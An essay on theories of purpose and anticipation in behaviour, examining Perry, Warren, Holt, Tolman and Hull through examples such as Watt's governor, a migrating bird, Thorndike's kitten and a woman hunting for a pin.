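E₁ is the first change in the environment, the cooler air of autumn, and Eₙ is the full winter in which the cycle ends. R₁ is the bird's first movement south, and R₂, R₃ and the rest are the later stages of its flight. R₁ does not offset E₁, and R₂ does not offset E₂. The cooler air has not yet harmed the bird, and the first movement south is not enough to protect it from winter. But the whole journey offsets the whole change to winter, because it takes the bird to a place where winter cannot hurt it. The combination O₁ + Eₙ, a summer bird in a winter landscape, never occurs, as it would have if the bird had stayed put or started too late.

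The minus sign in this formula can mislead. In the compensatory case, we could subtract each response from its own disturbance and get zero every time. Here, subtracting term by term is meaningless, because the early E's indicate trouble but don't measure it. Autumn air is an awkward example of such a sign, because it is also a little of the cold that the bird has to escape, so the bird could be described as simply correcting a chill. The distance it flies counts against this, since a bird that was only correcting a chill could stop at the first warm valley. The case would be even clearer if the shortening days prompted the bird to leave, because a short day does it no harm.

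### Running from an enemy in the distance

Perry's other example is an animal that runs from an enemy. In a version with invented figures, a hare sees a fox 80 metres away, and the hare's burrow is 100 metres off in the opposite direction. The hare runs at 10 metres per second and the fox at 15.

After the hare has run for one second, the fox is 75 metres behind. The hare's first response has not offset anything, because the gap has shrunk, and it goes on shrinking by 5 metres every second. After ten seconds the hare reaches its burrow with the fox still 30 metres away. The flight as a whole has offset the pursuit, although no single second of it did.

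The figures also show why the hare has to start early. The fox needs 12 seconds to reach the burrow and the hare needs 10, so the hare can wait at most 2 seconds. If it waits for 3, the fox is 35 metres away when the hare starts, and catches it 30 metres short of the burrow. If the hare waited for the fox to bite, as the throat waits for the crumb, it would have no chance to make its correction. Perry therefore finds this principle, to some degree, in every protective reflex that starts from sight, hearing or smell, because an animal can use these senses to detect things that have not reached it yet.

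The hare fits one of Perry's conditions badly. He required the environment to act independently of the organism, as the seasons do, but a fox swerves when the hare swerves, so the hare must respond partly to the fox's response to it. Perry could say that the fox's arrival and speed are independent of the hare, and that this is enough to give the hare something to adjust to. Still, a series of E's that changes with every R is more complicated than the coming of winter, and his formula does not allow for it.

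Perry also considers the chase from the fox's side. The fox's first strides bring it no food, and the pursuit achieves nothing without the catch. The pursuit as a whole responds to the hare's flight as a whole, and its result is a further stage in satisfying hunger, so it is both preparatory and progressive. Nahas lists three types of adjustment in Perry and describes the last as the anticipatory maintenance of an equilibrium. This description fits the hare and the bird but not the fox. "Preparatory" describes when a response begins, while "compensatory" and "progressive" describe what it achieves, so an early response can be either. Nest-building, another of Perry's examples, is both early and progressive, since a nest is no use until there are eggs to put in it.

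A bird that hatched in May has never been through a winter, so memory of winter cannot explain why it flies south. Lillie held that such an instinct has all the marks of a simple reflex. The animal reacts in a constant way to a condition that constantly recurs. The reaction differs only in being more complex and in having to occur partly in advance, because the situation takes time to develop. Perry accepts this and adds that natural selection could account for it. The seasons are as regular a feature of a place as its food, and the animals that tend to survive there will be those whose responses fit the whole cycle. He sees no reason why selection could not produce migration if it can produce the cough.

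One formula therefore covers every case, from the thermostat to the bird:

E + R = C

E is what the environment does, R is the response, and C is the constant result or rule, whether that is zero or the next term in a series. For the bird, E and R each stand for a whole series. Perry calls all such behaviour automatic because the response follows from the stimulus by a fixed rule. This includes the bird's departure in September, months before the cold that would have killed it.

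## Did Warren's example confuse feedback with anticipation?

Nahas says in a footnote that, from the point of view of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines that began in the 1940s), Warren was conflating negative feedback with what Nahas calls "anticipatory negative feedback". Nahas equates the first with Perry's compensatory adjustment and the second with preparatory adjustment. Warren's definition of purpose requires anticipation, so Nahas puts it under preparatory adjustment, with the bird that leaves before winter. But Perry put the governor under compensatory adjustment, with the cough. If both are right, the governor does not fit Warren's own definition of purpose.

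Nahas makes this charge himself and does not credit it to anyone of Warren's time. Warren could hardly have encountered the objection in these words in 1916, since Perry had not yet published his distinction and engineers had no general theory of feedback. In *The Engineering of Purpose*, Cziko traces engineers' clearer understanding of feedback to electrical work such as Harold Black's telephone amplifier of 1927. Engineers drew diagrams of their circuits, which let them follow a machine's output as it came back to control the input.

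It still seems fair to hold Warren to the distinction, since his definition of purpose depends on it. A person can understand the difference between putting on a coat before going out and fetching one after starting to shiver without any technical knowledge.

Warren's conclusion follows only if the governor shares what makes a process purposive, which on his definition is anticipation. He might reply that he was only drawing an analogy, which is how Nahas describes it, and someone who compares an atom to a solar system has not confused the two. But an analogy based on some other likeness would not support his conclusion.

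### A wheel with a warning

The hypothetical wheel from the start of the discussion shows what anticipation would add. Its set speed is 100 revolutions per minute (rpm). A new loom would slow it by 20 rpm, but the governor restores 4 rpm for each rpm the wheel falls below its set speed. With the governor alone, the wheel settles at 96 rpm.

Now suppose that a worker has to stand on a loose floorboard to attach the loom, and that a rod runs from the board to the steam valve. When he steps on the board, the rod opens the valve far enough to add 20 rpm, and a catch holds it there. The steam takes a moment to arrive, and so does the load, because he still has to fit the belt. If the two reach the wheel together, the error e is

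e = 20 − 20 − 4e, and therefore e = 0.

The wheel stays at 100, and the governor could not keep it there by itself. Here the rod holds the valve open, and the governor makes no correction.

Engineers call this feedforward, which is control that acts on a measured or predicted disturbance before it has changed the controlled quantity. It depends on the warning being true. Suppose the worker steps on the board, changes his mind and goes to lunch. The extra steam arrives and the load doesn't, so

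e = 0 − 20 − 4e, and therefore e = −20 / (1 + 4) = −4.

The negative sign means that the wheel is too fast, at 104 rpm. The governor has removed 16 of the 20 rpm that the rod added. Without the governor, the wheel would have reached 120 rpm.

In general, if the load takes away L and the rod adds A, the governor reduces the difference between them to a fifth:

e = (L − A) / 5

The steady speeds for a few cases, in rpm, are as follows.

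| What happens | Governor alone | Floorboard alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, then a load of 20 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Warning, then no load | 100 | 120 | 104 |
| Warning, then a load of 30 | 94 | 90 | 98 |
| Loss of 20 with no warning | 96 | 80 | 96 |

The last row could represent a loom that someone attached without touching the floorboard, or a fall in boiler pressure. Watt's governor compensates for either because it responds to the engine's speed, whatever caused it to change, whereas the floorboard compensates only for loads whose attachment involves touching the board.

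This is perhaps the main practical reason for preferring feedback, and it also makes feedback a poor example of anticipation. The cybernetician McCulloch, whom Nahas quotes, called such machines "error-operated", because they do nothing until there is an error. The cruise control described in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* works the same way. A speedometer turns the rotation of the wheels into an electrical signal, and a comparator checks this against one for the speed the driver wants. On a hill, the car has to slow down a little before the two signals differ, but a driver who sees the hill coming can press the accelerator at the bottom.

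The two devices also go wrong in different ways. The floorboard can give a false alarm even when every part of it works, because the worker can step on it without a load following. A woman who wears her coat on a day that turns out warm has made the same kind of mistake. An ordinary governor cannot make this mistake because its operation involves no prediction. If its belt slips, the spindle turns too slowly for the speed of the engine and the valve opens when it should not, but that is a mistake about how fast the engine is running now.

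### Does a prompt correction count?

When Alfred Russel Wallace compared natural selection to the governor of a steam engine in 1858, he wrote that the governor corrects irregularities "almost before they become evident". Somebody watching a good engine might well have thought that it corrected them before they became evident. When the load arrives, the wheel begins to slow towards 80 rpm, but the governor keeps it from getting there. With the same heavy wheel as before, which moves a tenth of the way to its balancing speed in each interval, the speed after five intervals is about 96.1 rpm with the governor and 91.8 rpm without it. Warren could say that the valve opens at 98 rpm to prevent the much larger drop that would have followed.

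Lillie's point about instinct makes this defence stronger than it looks. If a small part of the coming winter is enough to trigger the birds' instinct, then a loss of 2 rpm, as a small part of a loss of 20, could also be a sign of the larger loss.

An engineer watching a dial could take a speed of 98 as a sign of what is coming, but the governor does not respond to it as a sign. The wheel passes 98 on its way down after the load arrives. Suppose it settles at 96 and the worker then removes the loom. The governor is still adding 16 rpm, so the balancing speed is now 116, and in the next interval the wheel rises by a tenth of the difference, from 96 to 98. The governor adds 8 rpm at 98 both times, although the wheel is slowing in the first case and recovering in the second. Days in late March and late September are about the same length, yet birds fly north in March and south in September.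 If they responded to the length of the day as the governor responds to speed, they would do the same in both months.

Accepting Warren's example would also create a difficulty for him. A cough prevents whatever a crumb would have done further down the windpipe. If preventing a worse error is enough for anticipation, the cough counts as anticipation, and so does every correction made in time to do any good. Holt's swimming creature would qualify each time it turned back towards the light before straying further. Warren's extra requirement would then exclude nothing that Holt had allowed.

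Perry says the bird reacts to "the prospect or threat" of a disturbance. An ordinary governor reacts to the part of the disturbance that has already happened.

### Governors that respond to acceleration

Some governors did respond differently to a wheel that was slowing down than to one that was speeding up. In an inertia governor, which engine-builders were using by the end of the nineteenth century, the shaft carries a heavy mass that can swing a little way around it. When the shaft slows suddenly, the mass keeps going, moves ahead of it and opens the valve. The faster the shaft is slowing, the harder the mass pushes, so the governor responds to acceleration as well as to speed.

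Suppose that the wheel is at 99 rpm and losing 2 rpm every second, and that the builder has chosen the mass and linkage so that the valve goes where the speed would call for it in three seconds' time if the fall continued. Then the valve is set for

99 − (2 × 3) = 93 rpm.

An ordinary governor would respond to an error of 1 by adding 4 rpm. This one responds as if the error were 7 and adds 28. If the wheel were at 99 and *gaining* 2 rpm a second, the forecast would be 105, and the governor would close the valve enough to take off 20 rpm, although the wheel was still too slow. This looks much more like anticipation. Like anticipation, the forecast can also be mistaken, since the fall might have been about to stop by itself.

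Nahas's phrase "anticipatory negative feedback" suits an inertia governor better than it suits the floorboard. The wheel's speed has no effect on what the floorboard does, so the floorboard is not feedback. An inertia governor is still feedback, because the wheel's motion moves the valve, which in turn alters the wheel's motion. It anticipates a further loss of speed, but only once the load has started to slow the wheel.

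Once the wheel has settled at a steady speed, its acceleration is zero, so the forecast equals the present speed and the equation is again e = 20 − 4e. The wheel still ends up at 96. The forecast may reduce the swings along the way, which is useful in a fast engine, but it doesn't remove the final error.

Whether an inertia governor anticipates in Perry's sense depends on when a disturbance begins to alter the system. When the load first comes on, the wheel is still turning at 100 but already decelerating. Someone who cares only about speed can say that nothing has gone wrong yet, but the disturbance has already altered the system if its state includes the forces on the wheel. Perry's examples of compensation and preparation are too different from each other to settle a case like this one, and perhaps it doesn't need settling. Nahas's charge would have been much harder to make if Warren had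 chosen an inertia governor. But in the phrases Nahas quotes, Warren mentions only "the regulator", which Nahas describes in his summary as regulating the speed of a wheel.

### Measuring the load itself

A governor can also measure the load instead of the trend. Control engineers often credit the idea to the French engineer Jean-Victor Poncelet, who proposed around 1830 to regulate an engine by the resistance it had to overcome instead of by its speed. One way is to put a spring coupling in the shaft between the engine and the looms. A heavier load twists the spring further, and a linkage driven by the twist opens the valve wider. If a load that would slow the wheel by 20 rpm opens the valve enough to add 20 rpm, the wheel in principle stays at 100 rpm.

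In practice, someone has to match the linkage's correction to the load. If the linkage adds only 17 rpm for a load of 20, a wheel with no other governor settles at 97 rpm, and nothing in the machine corrects the 3 rpm shortfall. Like the floorboard, the linkage also would not respond to a drop in boiler pressure. A builder could add an ordinary governor to counter both problems, which would reduce the shortfall to 0.6 rpm.

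This arrangement is feedforward by the engineers' definition, since it acts on a measured disturbance before the speed has changed. But the load is already there when the spring twists, so the spring anticipates the slowing of the wheel but not the arrival of the loom, whereas the floorboard anticipates both. Perhaps it is better to ask what a device anticipates than whether it does. The spring would probably have been good enough for Warren's purposes, since the valve opens because of a loss of speed that has not happened yet, and we can explain this entirely by describing a few pieces of metal.

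So Warren could have drawn on machines that anticipate, at least in a modest way, and some of them had been built. But this does not justify the example he is supposed to have used, because a reader in 1916 who was told only that a governor regulates the speed of a wheel would have pictured the spinning balls of a centrifugal governor.

### The engineer's foresight

Warren could also have answered from his own view of where a regulator's purpose comes from. If, as Nahas reads him, a self-regulating system has only the purpose that somebody gave it, then perhaps it also has only the anticipation that somebody gave it. The engineer who fitted the governor did not know which looms would come and go, or when, but she expected the load to vary and built something to deal with it. On this view, the governor is anticipatory only in the sense that it reflects her expectation, as an angry letter reflects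 its writer's anger.

The governor's builder did anticipate the loads, but builders anticipate in this way whenever they make anything useful. A builder puts a roof on a house because he expects rain, but the roof does not respond to signs of rain or to anything else. If the builder's expectation makes the roof anticipatory, Warren could have used a roof as his example, and the governor's moving parts would be irrelevant to the argument.

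Perry replies more generally that he sees no reason why automatic heating plants "might not have originated in the course of nature", and he warns against confusing how people invent a mechanism with how it works. If a thermostat came together by chance, with nobody anticipating what it would do, it would still switch the furnace on at the same temperatures as one made in a factory.

This also applies to the bird. If natural selection produced migration, as Perry suggests, the bird's mechanism for leaving early exists because of past winters. But the bird still leaves in response to a sign of cold that has not arrived. Similarly, somebody designed the floorboard, but it still opens the valve before the load comes. An ordinary governor also has a designer, yet it opens the valve afterwards, so we cannot tell from a device's history whether it anticipates.

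### Does anything in the governor stand for the future?

The woman with the coat has a thought about the cold, which neither a roof nor a floorboard seems to have. Someone might hold that anticipation in the full sense requires an inner state that represents a future one. Philosophers of cognitive science have argued, for other reasons, over whether Watt's governor represents anything.

On the standard view, a mind works by operating on representations, inner states that stand for things, roughly as a digital computer does. In 1995 Tim van Gelder used the Watt governor to suggest an alternative. The psychologist François Tonneau summarises his claim as being that the governor is a machine without representations, and that cognition may be more like such a machine than like a computer. A computer doing the governor's job would measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate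 a change in the valve, make the change and then start again. Watt's governor has no such sequence of steps. Its arms, valve and engine all move together, each continuously affecting the others. Three years later van Gelder (1998), in *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science*, put the wider view in a slogan, "cognitive agents are dynamical systems", and defended it as an open empirical hypothesis. (A dynamical system here is a set of quantities that change together over time according to some rule.)

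Van Gelder rejected the obvious objection that the angle of the arms stands for the speed of the engine. He argued that the angle and the speed continually influence each other, and that the angle matches the speed only when the system has settled, so their relation is too complex for one simply to stand for the other.

William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle does represent the speed. The linkage can't use the engine's speed directly to move the valve, so Watt added the spindle and arms to turn the speed into a position, which it can use. *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), a post on a psychology blog, is by a longtime admirer of van Gelder's argument who still liked it but thought that Bechtel might be right about part of it.

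Bechtel seems to have the stronger argument, at least if "represents" only means standing in for something so that another part can use it. A short delay doesn't rule that out, since a thermometer that reads a little late still represents the temperature. The dispute hardly matters for Warren, though, because neither view has the governor representing the future. If van Gelder is right, nothing in it represents anything, and if Bechtel is right, the angle represents the engine's present speed, or strictly its speed a moment ago, since real arms take time to swing.

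The set speed is a better candidate for a future state. In a cruise control, one of the two signals represents the speed the driver wants, which the car may not have reached yet. In Watt's governor, the lengths of the arms and the adjustment of the linkage represent the wanted speed less explicitly. But wanting a state is different from expecting it, and the setting stays at 100 even when the boiler is about to run dry. The woman in the snow wants to be warm and expects to be cold, and she acts early only because of what she expects. A governor has something like her want, but it has no equivalent of the expectation that makes her act early.

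An inertia governor comes closer to anticipation. When the wheel is at 99 rpm and slowing, the linkage is where it would be at a steady 93 rpm. If Bechtel's test is right, that position stands for 93 rpm, a speed the wheel has not reached and may never reach. In that case, the valve is acting on a forecast of the wheel's speed, though a very small one.

Alistair Isaac, in *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation*, thinks that people on van Gelder's side of the argument rely too heavily on intuitions about simple systems like the governor. He suggests they think instead about the MONIAC, a water-driven computer that the economist Bill Phillips built in 1949, with tanks and pipes representing the flows of money in a national economy. Like the governor, it has no digital steps, yet its water levels plainly stand for something. An operator could turn a valve that stood for a tax and watch where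 the levels settled, before any government had changed the tax. So a machine made of continuously moving parts can represent a future state. The governor can't do this because it isn't connected to anything that carries information about later speeds, not because its parts move continuously.

Anticipation in Perry's sense still doesn't require inner representation. His bird need not picture winter, and the floorboard certainly doesn't picture a loom, but both respond early to a sign, which is all Perry required. If Warren wanted foresight like the woman's, he would have had to require more, and then even his best machines might have failed.

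### What Warren loses

Warren's example does seem to confuse feedback with anticipation. A governor that responds only to speed acts only after an error has occurred, so it does not anticipate as a person does when putting on a coat before getting cold. It is therefore not purposive by Warren's own definition.

It is less certain whether Warren was confused, because that depends on what he meant by anticipation, which the few phrases Nahas quotes don't settle. He may have used the word loosely enough to include preventing a larger error. In that case the governor fits his definition, but so do the cough and Holt's swimmer, and he loses the stricter account of purpose he wanted. It is hard to see how he could keep both the example and the strict definition.

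His other claim, that mechanism does not exclude purpose, still largely holds. It needs only one example of a mechanism that anticipates, and the floorboard is one. It opens the valve before the load arrives and can give a false alarm, yet a plank, a rod and a catch account for everything it does. Anyone who accepts Warren's definition has to accept that this contraption falls "into the purposive type" with no entelechy in it.

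Oddly, the cyberneticians whose point of view Nahas adopts would also have agreed with Warren that the governor is teleological. They would have rejected his reason, though, because they counted ordinary feedback as teleological without requiring a forecast. Perry was more reluctant, and thought that even the bird, which does leave before the winter, might not be acting for the sake of anything.

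## Is anticipation enough for purpose, or must the system learn?

Perry did not think it nonsense to talk about a thermostat in terms of purpose. He said we could call 20 degrees good for the house, since the heating plant tends to maintain it, and call an open window bad. He wrote that the important thing was "to distinguish principles, and not to label them". But he thought it would be more convenient to use the words in a narrower sense, which excludes even the bird that flies south before winter.

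### What the response depends on

Perry's reason comes from his general formula, E + R = C, in which the environment's action and the response add up to a constant result. Suppose a cold night would lower a house's temperature by 5 degrees, and the furnace raises it by 5. On a colder night, both figures are 8. The house stays at 20 degrees on both nights. The weather varies by itself, so it is the independent variable, and the furnace's output depends on it.

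Perry agrees that such a house is adapted to its surroundings, but he denies that the furnace burns *because of* the 20 degrees. It burns because the room is cold, and the constant temperature only describes how the house behaves. For the 20 degrees to be the reason, the result would have to be the independent variable, so that the furnace burned when burning would lead to 20 degrees and otherwise did not.

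Perry did not turn this into a test, but we can do so by changing the effect of a response while keeping the stimulus the same. Suppose somebody replaces the furnace with a cooler and connects it to the same wires. On the next cold night the thermostat switches on the cooler, the house gets colder, and the cooler stays on. A governor with a reversed linkage behaves in much the same way. When the wheel slows, the governor closes the valve, which slows the wheel further and makes the governor close the valve more.

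A young bird on its first migration sets off in September even if the valley where its kind spend the winter has dried up, because the same autumn air prompts it to leave. Although anticipation changes when the response begins, the response still does not depend on whether the journey will do any good.

Perry does not discuss one objection to this. In a governor with its linkage the right way round, each correction changes the speed that the next one depends on. So the governor's response does depend on its results, at least the most recent ones.

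Perry could reply that these results change how much steam the governor adds but not its rule for adding steam. The governor in the invented example restores 4 rpm for each rpm of error, whether this steadies the wheel or wrecks it. Perry was looking for something that would change its rule in response to a bad result.

### The kitten in the box

Perry explained purpose in terms of learning in "Docility and Purposiveness" (1918) and "A Behavioristic View of Purpose" (1921). He used "docility" in its old sense of teachability, to mean the capacity to select and change one's actions through trial and learning.

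As Nahas explains, Perry thought this kind of learning involves two propensities. A higher propensity drives the animal's efforts and determines what counts as success. The lower propensities are the particular actions the animal tries, some of which it keeps as means to success. Perry illustrated this with the maxim "if at first you don't succeed, try, try again". The higher propensity explains why the animal tries again and why its first try was a failure.

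The psychologist Edward Thorndike supplied a good case, which Edward Chace Tolman quotes at length in *Instinct and Purpose* (1920). Thorndike shut a hungry kitten in a box with food outside. The kitten tried to squeeze through any opening, clawed and bit at the bars, and pushed its paws out to claw at anything loose. It kept this up for eight or ten minutes. Usually it happened to catch a loop of wire or lift a wooden latch, the door opened, and the kitten went out and ate. Over repeated trials it gradually learned the act that opened the door.

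On Perry's account, the clawing, biting and squeezing belong to the lower propensities, and the higher one is to get out. Some invented figures show how the two fit together. Suppose that the kitten has four acts and chooses among them at random. Each act starts with a weight of 1, and whenever an act opens the door its weight rises by 1. If clawing the loop is what works, and it has worked n times so far, the chance that the kitten claws the loop on any one try is

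p = (n + 1) / (n + 4)

and on average it needs 1/p tries to get out.

| Earlier escapes | Chance of clawing the loop | Average tries needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2/3 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 3/4 | 1.33 |

After eight escapes, the experimenter disconnects the loop, so that only lifting the latch will open the door. The kitten still claws mostly at the loop. Lifting the latch has a weight of 1 out of a total of 12, so the next escape takes 12 tries on average. After twenty escapes by the latch, the average falls back to about 1.5.

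The kitten is as hungry as before, and the box looks the same. Only the results of the kitten's acts have changed, and its acts have changed with them. This did not happen with the thermostat and the cooler. The kitten lifts the latch today because lifting it opened the door yesterday, so nothing in the future acts on the present. Perry can now talk about means as well, since the kitten has kept one act and dropped others because of what each led to.

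Natural selection looks awkwardly similar to learning. Among the ancestors of today's migrating birds, those that flew south presumably left more young than those that stayed, so birds now fly south because of what flying south led to in the past. If past results make the kitten's clawing purposive, it is unclear why they would not make the birds' flight purposive too.

One answer is that the individual bird has learned nothing. If its one response fails, it dies, whereas the kitten survives its failures and tries something else. The species has no equivalent of the higher propensity either, since nothing makes it keep producing new responses until one gets it through a winter. The difference may be one of principle, or it may only be that a population changes in one case and a single animal in the other. Perry seems to have assumed that purposes belong to single animals.

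### Does trying count without learning?

Tolman had taken courses at Harvard while Holt and Perry were teaching there, and by 1920 he was at the University of California. He drew a different conclusion about the same kitten, because he thought its behaviour would be teleological even if the kitten showed no sign of learning to get out.

Tolman began by comparing a person to a slot machine, in which stimuli are the pennies and actions are the candy. The comparison fails because the same penny can produce different candy. For example, a man may cry over a book one day and laugh at it the next. Tolman therefore added internal states, which he called determining adjustments, that make one group of actions ready and may lock others. An angry man, for instance, may refuse food. One adjustment can also depend on another. When a man walks to confront a business rival, his walking adjustment depends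 on his anger, which depends on an adjustment to do with business.

Hunger arouses a food-getting adjustment in the kitten, and this adjustment readies it to claw, bite and squeeze. Tolman thought each of these acts had a definite stimulus, even though their order looks random. The stimulus was often whatever part of the cage the kitten's last movement had brought it up against. The kitten keeps trying until one act opens the door. It then eats, which removes the hunger that started the acts. For Tolman, the adjustment provides the purpose, the acts are the means, and the purpose is fulfilled when the adjustment is removed.

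He took another example from E. P. Swindle, who watched a Brazilian bird build a nest in a zoo in 1915. The bird bit at the air and threw a stick out of the nest. It once pulled at a twig so tangled that many others came out with it, but it still ended up with a neat nest.

This is awkward for Perry, who had counted nest-building as automatic and accepted Lillie's view that an animal with an instinct reacts in a constant way to a constant condition. The movements varied even though the nest was constant enough. Perry could say that every bite was a fixed response to some unnoticed stimulus, and Tolman would have agreed. But then many of the responses undid earlier ones, so E + R = C could describe only nest-building as a whole.

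Tolman also seems right that the higher propensity can be present before any learning. In the invented example, a kitten that forgot everything overnight would need four tries on average every day, but each time it would keep struggling until the door opened and then stop. It is hard to deny that this kitten is trying to get out.

Perry's best reply is about means. The forgetful kitten claws the loop because the loop is in front of it, and it bites the bars just as readily. Tolman calls all these acts means, but that is a broad use of the word, since biting never got the kitten out. Persistence may be enough to show that an animal has an end, but until the results of its acts affect what it does, there is little reason to say that it does one thing rather than another *for the sake of* that end.

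Neither view supports the claim that a governor has a purpose. Tolman's criterion for purpose required the acts to vary while the effort persisted, but a governor can only move its valve, so it has no alternative if the valve jams.

### Two eyes and two fins

Holt required less for purpose than either of them. In *The Freudian Wish and its Place in Ethics* (1915), he borrowed Freud's word "wish" for any course of action that a living body carries out, or is ready to carry out, with regard to something in its surroundings. He thought purpose, in any sense of the word, was the same thing as a wish.

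His imagined swimmer shows how little this takes. It uses two eye-spots and two fins to steer towards a light. A nerve runs from each spot to the fin on the *opposite* side, so light from the right drives the left fin and turns the body to the right, like a rowboat with one oar. If the light moves, the creature turns and follows it.

The crossed nerves are essential. If each spot worked the fin on its own side, light from the right would turn the creature to the left, and it would swim away from the light. The spots, nerves and fins would be the same, so a list of them would not show which way the creature would swim. Holt complained that biologists had made this mistake with real animals by describing the reflexes and leaving out the organisation, like someone who describes a printing press as wheels and rollers.

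Holt therefore thought that looking inside the creature was the wrong way to understand what it does. Its movements depend on the lamp, he said, much as the earth's orbit depends on the sun. He accepted that, with its heat reflex added, the creature has two purposes, to seek light and to avoid being scalded. He also accepted that a bee needs only several thousand reflex paths to visit flowers and return to its own hive.

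Nahas points out that thermostats and governors would also count as purposive, without having to anticipate anything, because they respond to a particular feature of their surroundings.

The creature fails Perry's test. If we uncross its nerves, it keeps swimming away from the light, and where it ends up never changes its nerve connections. But Holt was not trying to meet that test. In a later chapter he insisted that the wish "contemplates no end whatsoever". He and Perry agreed about what the swimmer does but disagreed about whether purpose requires anything more.

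The comparison with the earth is a problem for Holt's definition. The earth's orbit varies with the position of the sun as regularly as the swimmer's course varies with the lamp. If regular dependence on an outside object were enough for purpose, the earth would have a purpose with regard to the sun. Holt does mention that a reflex, unlike the earth's motion, releases stored energy, as a trigger fires a pistol. To exclude the planets, he would have to make that part of the definition or add some other condition.

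### Hunting for a pin

Perry's paper of 1918 has an example that is harder for Holt. A woman is hunting for a pin. As Nahas quotes him, Perry says that she is not hunting for any particular pin, and that she can go on hunting even if there is no pin anywhere around her. (Perry writes of "the organism", which presumably was not how he spoke of people at home.)

If a purpose is a relation between behaviour and an object, there has to be an object. The swimmer has its lamp, but there may be no pin for the woman to find. The things she does respond to, such as the drawer, the carpet and the sewing box, don't identify her purpose, because she might search all of them in the same way for a button. The two searches differ in what would end them. If she is looking for a pin, she will stop when somebody hands her one, but go on looking if he hands her a button.

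Perry called finding a pin the "hypothetical complement" to a woman's search for one, and compared it to a key that would fit a certain lock if the key existed. The lock does exist, and its shape determines which key would fit, so a locksmith could describe the missing key in detail without having seen it. Perry held that the woman's higher propensity, which is already present while she searches, determines what would count as success in the same way.

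Holt had two possible answers. One was that complicated behaviour is directed at "a larger and more comprehensive situation" and not at a single object. But the woman's whole situation, including the drawers, may be the same when she is looking for a button. The other answer relied on his own definition, which included what a body is *ready* to do. He thought a purpose about to be carried out is already present in the set of the nerves and muscles, much as music is present in a phonograph record. So he could say the woman is ready to pick up a pin.

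That seems to be the better answer, but it requires Holt to give up much of his position. Readiness is a fact about the woman, whereas Holt had said that we miss the point if we look inside the organism. He could no longer say this in the case of the pin, because there may be no pin outside her to find.

In 1950 the philosopher Richard Taylor raised an older problem against the cyberneticians' definition of purpose as behaviour that reaches a definite correlation with another object or event. Nothing can be correlated with a pin that does not exist, so by that definition a search for one would have no purpose, or none that had to do with pins. Israel Scheffler took up the difficulty again in 1959, calling it the problem of the missing goal-object.

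Behaviour can also fit too many possible goals. If the pin turns up in the sewing box, the woman's hand has reached a definite position with respect to the pin, but also with respect to the thread and the scissors. To show that the pin was her goal, we need to know what would have ended her search, as well as where her hand ended up.

This problem arises for governors as well as minds. While the extra loom stays attached, the wheel never returns to its set speed, so nothing runs at the speed the governor corrects towards. We can still identify that speed by looking inside the machine, at the arms and the linkage.

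### Can anybody observe a purpose?

Behaviourists were uncomfortable with needing a goal inside the animal, because a propensity cannot be observed and they had set out to study what animals do instead of what people report about their own minds.

Tolman at first held that purpose could be observed directly. In 1925 he argued that it is in the behaviour itself, in the way an animal persists until it reaches a particular end. An observer could check this by moving obstacles and seeing whether the animal adjusted its path and arrived at the same place. Tolman criticised William McDougall, who openly said that we *infer* purposes from behaviour. Tolman's student Zing-Yang Kuo then accused him of making the same inference without admitting it.

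The example of the kitten suggests that Kuo was right. Tolman says that the kitten has a food-getting adjustment, which lasts until it eats. But in the passage Tolman quotes, Thorndike says that the kitten "does not pay very much attention to the food outside" and seems simply to be struggling to escape. The two men attributed different goals to the same clawing and biting, and closer observation of that one trial could not settle the disagreement.

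We could perhaps settle what the kitten is after by changing the trial. If a well-fed kitten struggles as hard as a hungry one, it is probably not after food. If a hungry kitten gets out, finds no food and keeps searching, escape was not its only goal. We are still inferring the goal, but we can check the inference, just as we can check a diagnosis made from symptoms.

Tolman soon retreated to roughly this position. By 1928 he accepted that purpose was inferred, but denied that this made it "mentalistic or introspectionistic", since he did not define purposes by how they feel. The compromise seems reasonable, though Nahas calls it precarious. Tolman was placing the source of purpose inside the organism while claiming that purpose was only an objective feature of behaviour.

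The explanation may also be empty. If our only evidence that the kitten has a propensity to escape is that it struggles, then saying it struggles because of the propensity explains nothing. Explanations that appealed to entelechy had the same fault. The comparison with a fed kitten also helps here, because an experimenter can record how long an animal has gone without food before seeing whether it struggles.

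Albert Hofstadter made a complaint like Kuo's against Perry in 1941. He wanted a way of recognising teleological behaviour "independently of internal structure of the agent in the process". Perry was clearly open to this complaint, since he had said that purposive behaviour is internally conditioned and that something besides the stimulus must decide an action's direction. Nahas adds that Perry never made clear what a propensity is. It sometimes sounds like an impulse, sometimes like trying, and sometimes like what Tolman later called a cognitive map, an inner picture of where things are.

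Hofstadter's demand may be easier to meet than it seems. We found out what the woman was looking for from her behavior alone, by offering her a button and then a pin. In the invented example of the kitten, the higher propensity consists of only two rules, one that keeps the kitten trying while the door is shut and one that raises the weight of an act when the door opens. An experimenter could work out both rules from the kitten's behavior by repeatedly changing the latch. But she would need many trials, and until she had run them she would be guessing about something inside the kitten.

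### Hull's early dog

In 1943, according to Nahas, the psychologist Clark Hull attacked the idea of using behaviour to infer an inner propensity towards a goal. He had already looked for an alternative, and in 1930 he set out part of the mechanism in *Knowledge and Purpose*. If ordinary conditioning could produce behaviour that looks purposive, an explanation would not need to start from purposes.

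He considered a series of events in the world, S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on, each of which evokes a response from the animal, R₁, R₂, R₃. Every response also produces a stimulus inside the animal, such as the feeling of its own muscles moving. Call these s₁, s₂, s₃. The feeling from the first response, s₁, is present at the same time as the second event, S₂. Hull then applied a principle that he called redintegration: any stimulus present at or near the time of a response tends to acquire the power to evoke that response by itself. Since s₁ is there whenever the animal makes R₂, it comes to evoke R₂ without any help from S₂. The same happens further along, so the first event can set off the whole chain:

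S₁ → R₁ → s₁ → R₂ → s₂ → R₃ → s₃ → R₄

Suppose a dog hates baths. It lifts its head when it hears the tap running, stands up when it hears its owner's steps, backs away when it sees the towel, and bolts when it feels the water. These events come two seconds apart, so the water arrives six seconds after the dog hears the tap. After enough baths, the feeling produced by each response sets off the next. If each link takes half a second, the dog lifts its head at the sound of the tap and bolts a second and a half later, four and a half seconds before the water would have touched it.

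This is anticipation in Perry's sense, since the dog responds to a sign before the disturbance reaches it. It can also give a false alarm, as the worker on the floorboard could, because the dog will bolt when somebody is only filling a bucket. The dog learned this response, whereas the migrating bird was presumably born with its own. Nothing in the derivation mentions a purpose.

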